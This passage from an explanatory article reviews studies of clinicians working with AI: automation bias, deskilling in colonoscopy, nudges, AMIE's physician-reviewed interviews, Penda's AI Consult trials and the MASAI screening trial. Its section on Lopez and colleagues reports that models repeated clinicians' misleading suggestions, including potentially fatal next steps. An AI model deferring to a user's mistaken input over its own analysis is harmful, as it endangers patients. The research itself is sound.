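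The formula shows how people can make a better system's results worse. An essay in *JAMA* also raises this danger, according to Medical Economics. But a doctor who is right in only 80% of cases can still improve on a model that is right in 90%, provided she intervenes mostly when the model is wrong. The experiments suggest that doctors find this difficult, particularly when the same features of a case mislead both them and the model.

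### Doctors who steer the model

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors also influence the model. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, some differing only in the amount of reasoning. Each model first worked on the case alone. It then saw the case again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

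In one condition, the list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. In the other, the list omitted the correct diagnosis and suggested next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them harmful.

The lists influenced the models' answers. The models proposed at least three of the same next steps as the expert in 20% of runs without the expert's list and 54% of runs with it. The expert's list also raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though Lopez and colleagues point out that some of this gain is copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. The misleading list lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was significant for 14 of the 21 versions.

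Older models did worst. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points after a misleading list. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with reasoning switched off and 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. This supports the optimists, although more reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Harmful next steps were more likely to persist. Of the steps that clinicians had graded as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78%, GPT-5 at its highest setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11%. Some of these repetitions may not have come from the clinician, because a model can propose a bad step without any prompting.

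When a doctor's mistaken suspicion steers the model in this way, the model's error rate *e* rises among patients whose doctor is already wrong, and *c* falls because the doctor is reviewing her own idea.

Two countermeasures worked in the simulations. When the clinician's message expressed uncertainty, three of the newer models recovered the accuracy they had lost and kept the benefit of expert input. The second countermeasure was to run each model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5% on average. This method needs many times more computation, and the majority rule could also remove useful steps that the model proposes only occasionally. All the clinicians were simulated, so the results don't show how often real doctors mislead a model or how they respond when it disagrees.

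### Losing the skill to check

*c* may also fall over time if doctors who rely on a system get out of practice. The best-known evidence is a study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four Polish centres had begun using AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopy. The study compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

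Nineteen experienced doctors carried out the 1,443 procedures. According to Sánchez, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction of AI and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

A comparison of two periods can't isolate the effect of AI. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*), so the first period fell mainly in autumn and the second mainly in winter. The patients may have differed between the periods, and the study had no control group of doctors without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's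 *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but dispute what it means. In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they call it "skill reallocation". If software reliably searches for growths, doctors may put less effort into searching and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel. On this view, the change does harm only when the software is missing or wrong, but that is a large exception if doctors are expected to catch its mistakes.

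The Polish researchers replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses, and they called for better-designed trials. They also raised the possibility that trials comparing the same doctors with and without AI exaggerate its benefit, because doctors who are used to AI may do worse without it.

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also signed the Polish team's reply. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

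| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the result for the experienced doctors, who are the ones comparable with those in Poland, doesn't rule out a real loss, because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it. Several inexperienced doctors also performed very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14.

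*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, even reports signs that doctors learn from the software. The evidence doesn't yet show a lasting loss of skill, and all of it concerns spotting growths on a screen. Sánchez found no study that measured whether doctors become worse at diagnosis after using a chatbot for months. The question matters most for trainees, who might never acquire the skills that senior doctors already have.

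### Training, explanations and prompts to look again

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to introduce, but it doesn't prevent every mistake. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training. The training may still have reduced their errors, but the trial couldn't test this because every participant had taken the course.

A second remedy is to have the system explain its answers, so that a doctor can see where the reasoning goes wrong. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, so they don't show how the system reached it.

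Explanations should help more if they make checking quicker. People defer more to a system when its answer is hard to verify, according to the same review. A doctor can check the date of Mrs Keller's operation in seconds if the answer links to that line in her record, but the link won't help the doctor spot a fact the model left out.

Prompts to look again have the best experimental support so far, though it comes from a single trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these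 signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

That is about half of the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models. The physicians received both signals together, so nobody knows which of them helped. The preprint's summary gives one score for all six cases, which could hide a tendency to reject sound advice as well as bad. The warning light also depends on other models detecting the error. They may do so readily when a researcher has planted it, but less often when the case itself leads them all to a wrong answer. A green light on a wrong answer could then make a doctor check less than she would with no light.

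To address loss of skill, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. Sánchez suggests evaluating, as a safety measure, how often doctors overrule a system. That rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret by itself, since a low rate could mean that the model is excellent or that doctors have stopped checking it. A hospital could tell the two apart by giving its doctors practice cases with known answers, where some of the advice is sound and some is flawed, and measuring *c* and *r* directly.

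## Which working arrangements have improved care?

Whether a doctor catches a model's mistake depends partly on when she sees its answer and what she can do about it. Some researchers and clinics decide in advance who acts when, instead of giving doctors a chatbot to use as they like. They have tested at least four such arrangements, two of them on real patients.

### Two opinions and a synthesis

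*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of a customised GPT-4 that compares its assessment with the doctor's. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six unreleased cases that Goh and colleagues had also used.

In one group, the doctor first worked through a case with ordinary references, then pasted the case and her answers into the chat. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering her answers. It then listed where the two opinions agreed and differed, and criticised both. The doctor could then keep or change her answers. In the other group, the doctor pasted in the case at the start and saw the model's opinion before giving her own.

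Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. With ordinary references, doctors scored 75%. The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section, which was not significantly higher than the scores of doctors who used it. Based on the abstract's figures, doctors who saw the model's opinion first closed about two-thirds of the gap between the score with ordinary references and the model's score, and those who saw it second closed nearly half. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, where doctors used the chatbot as they liked, they closed about 11% of the gap.

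When doctors consulted the model second, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The 75% baseline is weak because the trial had no separate control group. It comes from the first answers of the doctors who answered on their own before consulting the model. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any improvement they would have made by looking at the case again without the model.

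The model's opinion also wasn't independent of the doctor's. In a matched sample, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% of the time when it wasn't. Software could prevent this by withholding the doctor's diagnoses until the model has finished its list.

The researchers contrast their gains of 7 and 10 points with the 2 points that Goh and colleagues found on the same cases, but this can't prove that the workflow made the difference. Only 8% of the new participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 between the trials, and different physicians graded the answers. A facilitator also showed every doctor how to paste in the whole case, which might have helped users of an ordinary chatbot just as much. Chance could explain part of the difference, since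 the earlier trial's wide confidence interval overlaps both of the new ones (4.0 to 9.6 and 4.7 to 15). To isolate the workflow's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign similar doctors to use the same model with or without it.

### An AI interview and a later signature

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients but leaves medical advice to a physician. This "guardrailed" AMIE conducts the interview much as the Boston version did, but a second AI agent checks each message before it is sent and rewrites any diagnosis or recommendation specific to the patient.

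After the interview, AMIE writes a clinical note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She can do this whenever she has time, whereas in the Boston study a physician had to watch each conversation live.

In a test of this arrangement, actors played 60 patients in typed conversations. Each case went to AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed every note without knowing who had written it, and another group of physicians rated the results.

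| Result | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Expected next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

An AI grader produced the first two rows. AMIE led on all three measures, but its plans included fewer than four in ten of the expected next steps. Omissions were again a problem for both AMIE and the human interviewers.

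Physician review didn't make AMIE's diagnoses more accurate. According to the raters, edits improved the diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The edits did improve follow-up advice, and physicians consistently removed invented statements. In one case AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then gave reasons why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician can catch that mistake only by checking the transcript.

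Vedadi and colleagues estimate that reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times come from an earlier study, so the trial didn't measure the saving. Physicians declined to send AMIE's message in four of the 60 cases. If each of those patients needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about 33%. In interviews, the reviewers said the work took considerable effort, and AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

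The comparison favours AMIE because the human interviewers had no training in this unusual way of working and had to type everything. Google also funded the study. Because all the patients were actors, the study can't show whether the arrangement improves anyone's health.

### A check that runs in the background

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built into the electronic record at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship, instead of a doctor. When the officer finishes part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or drugs, the tool sends her notes so far to GPT-4o. A green tick appears if the model finds no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which she can open or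 ignore. A red alert marks a possible serious error, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to follow the advice.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. The first version of its tool gave advice only when officers asked for it. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda then tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By that point, the officer had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

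The alerts can lead an officer to look for facts that nobody has recorded. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her find a heart murmur in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. A similar alert for Mrs Keller might have led someone to examine her calf.

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of its officers access to the tool in a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The treatment figures imply that, by the graders' standard, about 49% of visits with the tool still had a treatment error, compared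 with about 57% of visits without it.

Most of the benefit appeared after the first month. At first, officers who could see the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but didn't display. Penda then made the software faster, had experienced colleagues coach the others, and sent each officer her own rate of unresolved alerts. By the end, about 20% of visits in the AI group finished with a red alert, compared with 40% in the other group. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so the improvement came from the software around it and the way Penda managed its staff.

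An officer who took a green tick as approval would sometimes have missed an error. Graders found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the final diagnosis check was green, and a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final treatment check was green.

The share of visits in which officers with the tool triggered a red alert on their first attempt also fell during the study, from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the other group. The officers may have been learning medicine from the tool, the opposite of the loss of skill that some researchers fear. They may also have learned to word their notes to avoid alerts.

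That possibility also affects the main result, because the graders saw only the notes. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so an officer who asked the right question but didn't record the answer could look worse than a colleague whom the software had prompted to record it. Pairs of graders agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI paid for the study, chose the graders and took part in the analysis.

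Studies can avoid relying on notes by having a physician see the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this design at two Nigerian clinics, where health workers drafted a plan and could revise it after AI feedback. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, then judged the plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced.

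### What happened to the patients in Kenya

In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said eight days later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer.

A larger effort to measure outcomes followed immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

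Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, so a clinic with sicker patients could distort the unadjusted comparison. For example, one clinic treated 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without it, while another treated 90 with AI and 585 without it.

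The trial leaves open whether AI Consult makes a difference to patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from a tool that advises staff on mostly minor illnesses. With the same allowance for clustering, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to detect a 23% reduction reliably.

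The tool did improve the records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the tool had no clear effect on whether patients with fever received antibiotics or on the treatment of high blood pressure.

The effect may have been modest partly because officers rarely followed the tool's advice in full. The experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in 28%. Unlike in the earlier rollout, nobody added incentives to use the tool. The trial also began four days after the rollout study ended, at mostly the same clinics, so some officers in the control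 group may already have learned from AI Consult.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes the tool as safe. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to AI. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare, severe harm.

AI Consult might help less where patients see doctors with more training and easy access to specialists. But it might help more in clinics with weaker supervision, since Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them regular feedback. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the model cost about four US cents per patient.

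### Sorting mammograms by risk

Breast screening provides the clearest evidence that an arrangement using AI can save work without making patients worse off. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University in Sweden, enrolled about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in European screening. In the other group, image-analysis software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

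| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms. The results in the last row, which *The Lancet* published in 2026, matter more for safety. They cover interval cancers, which appear between a clear result and the next screening. These include cancers that radiologists missed and others that grew quickly, and they tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

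The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that the rate would be no more than 20% higher with AI, but it didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

It is also unclear how much finding the extra cancers at screening helped the women who had them. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. Longer follow-up would help distinguish these possibilities.

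General-purpose models can't simply take over this role. MASAI's software performs one narrow task on one kind of image, and its developers could train it on many mammograms with known outcomes. Its scores separate high-risk from low-risk images well enough for deciding who gets a second reader. A general model would need a score that meets the same condition as in deferral, but the stated confidence of the models in the brain-scan study did not meet it. Vedadi and colleagues also note that reading a second opinion written by AI may take more mental effort than using AI with images.

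Matching the amount of checking to the risk could still work for treatment planning. A hospital could have one doctor review a model's routine plans and two review the riskier ones. It could start with simple rules, such as a second review for every patient who has recently had surgery. Mrs Keller's plan would then get a second review however confident the model was. The hospital would need to run its own trial before reducing the checks on other patients, because MASAI did not measure how often a language model's plan omits a scan.

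### Timing, interruptions and outcomes

| Arrangement | When the clinician sees the advice | Cases with a required extra step | Who can act | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opinions and a synthesis | Before or after forming an opinion | All | A doctor with a written case | Scores on written cases |
| Guardrailed AMIE | After AMIE's interview | All | A physician who hasn't met the patient | Ratings of notes and plans |
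| AI Consult | After each part of the record | At least 35–45% of visits in 2025 | A clinical officer with the patient present | Errors in notes, treatment failure |
| MASAI | While reading the image | At most about 15% got an extra reading | A radiologist, who can recall the woman | Cancers found at and between screenings |

In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. Earlier advice isn't always better, though. The trial didn't plant errors, so we can't tell from it whether doctors who saw the opinion first were also more likely to adopt the model's mistakes. AI Consult comments after the officer has committed to an answer, while there is still time to change the plan.

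AI Consult interrupts often, although it is meant to step in only when an error is likely. More than a third of visits began with a red alert, partly because Penda set the tool to flag missing measurements such as temperature and pulse. Most of the alerts that experts reviewed were sound, so raising the threshold would have hidden some useful warnings. Lowering it would have caused more interruptions, and Penda found in testing that officers could start to ignore alerts if there were too many.

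The person who receives the advice also needs a way to check it. A clinical officer can examine the patient again within seconds of an alert. In the AMIE trial, the reviewing physician could only edit the note or ask for a follow-up consultation, and some reviewers said they wanted to contact the patient directly. A physician's sign-off the next morning would be too late for Mrs Keller, even if the note were good.

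The four arrangements can't be ranked because their outcomes are too different. A 7-point gain on written cases can't be compared with a 44% cut in readings. MASAI could show a clear result partly because its outcome, cancer, is closely tied to what the software looks for. AI Consult covers everything from coughs to chest pain, and most of those patients recover whatever the officer does, so a tool that prevented a few deaths a year could still have almost no visible effect on treatment failure.

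### What a stronger model would change

On written cases, a stronger model could make the synthesis unnecessary, since GPT-4 alone already scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. At the bedside, the doctor would still contribute facts that the model lacks, and a stronger model could make the synthesis more useful, especially if it were less easily swayed by the doctor's first answer. Lopez and colleagues found that some newer models were less easily swayed in this way.

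Physicians reviewing guardrailed AMIE's diagnoses already worsened more of them than they improved, so a better model would make it harder to justify their review on grounds of diagnostic accuracy. Review might still be worthwhile because the plans omitted most of the expected steps and because someone has to take responsibility for the advice. A stronger model that also wrote shorter notes would make review quicker.

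AI Consult would probably become more valuable, provided that officers act on its alerts:

share of errors prevented = share that the alerts flag × share of flagged errors that the officer corrects

Suppose the tool flags 60% of errors and officers correct half of those, preventing 30% of all errors. A better model that flagged 90% would raise this to 45%. With the old model, getting officers to correct 90% of the flagged errors would raise it to 54%, and doing both would raise it to 81%. Officers might also follow a stronger model's alerts more often if fewer were false alarms, but most of the alerts they failed to follow in the trial were already sound. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because slower reasoning models might have answered after the officer had moved on.

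Better software could allow breast screening clinics to stop having radiologists read the lowest-risk mammograms. MASAI didn't test this, because a radiologist read every image. Skipping those readings would save more work, but no radiologist would then have a chance to notice a cancer that the software had scored as low risk. The clinic might learn of the mistake only when the woman found a lump or came back for her next screening.
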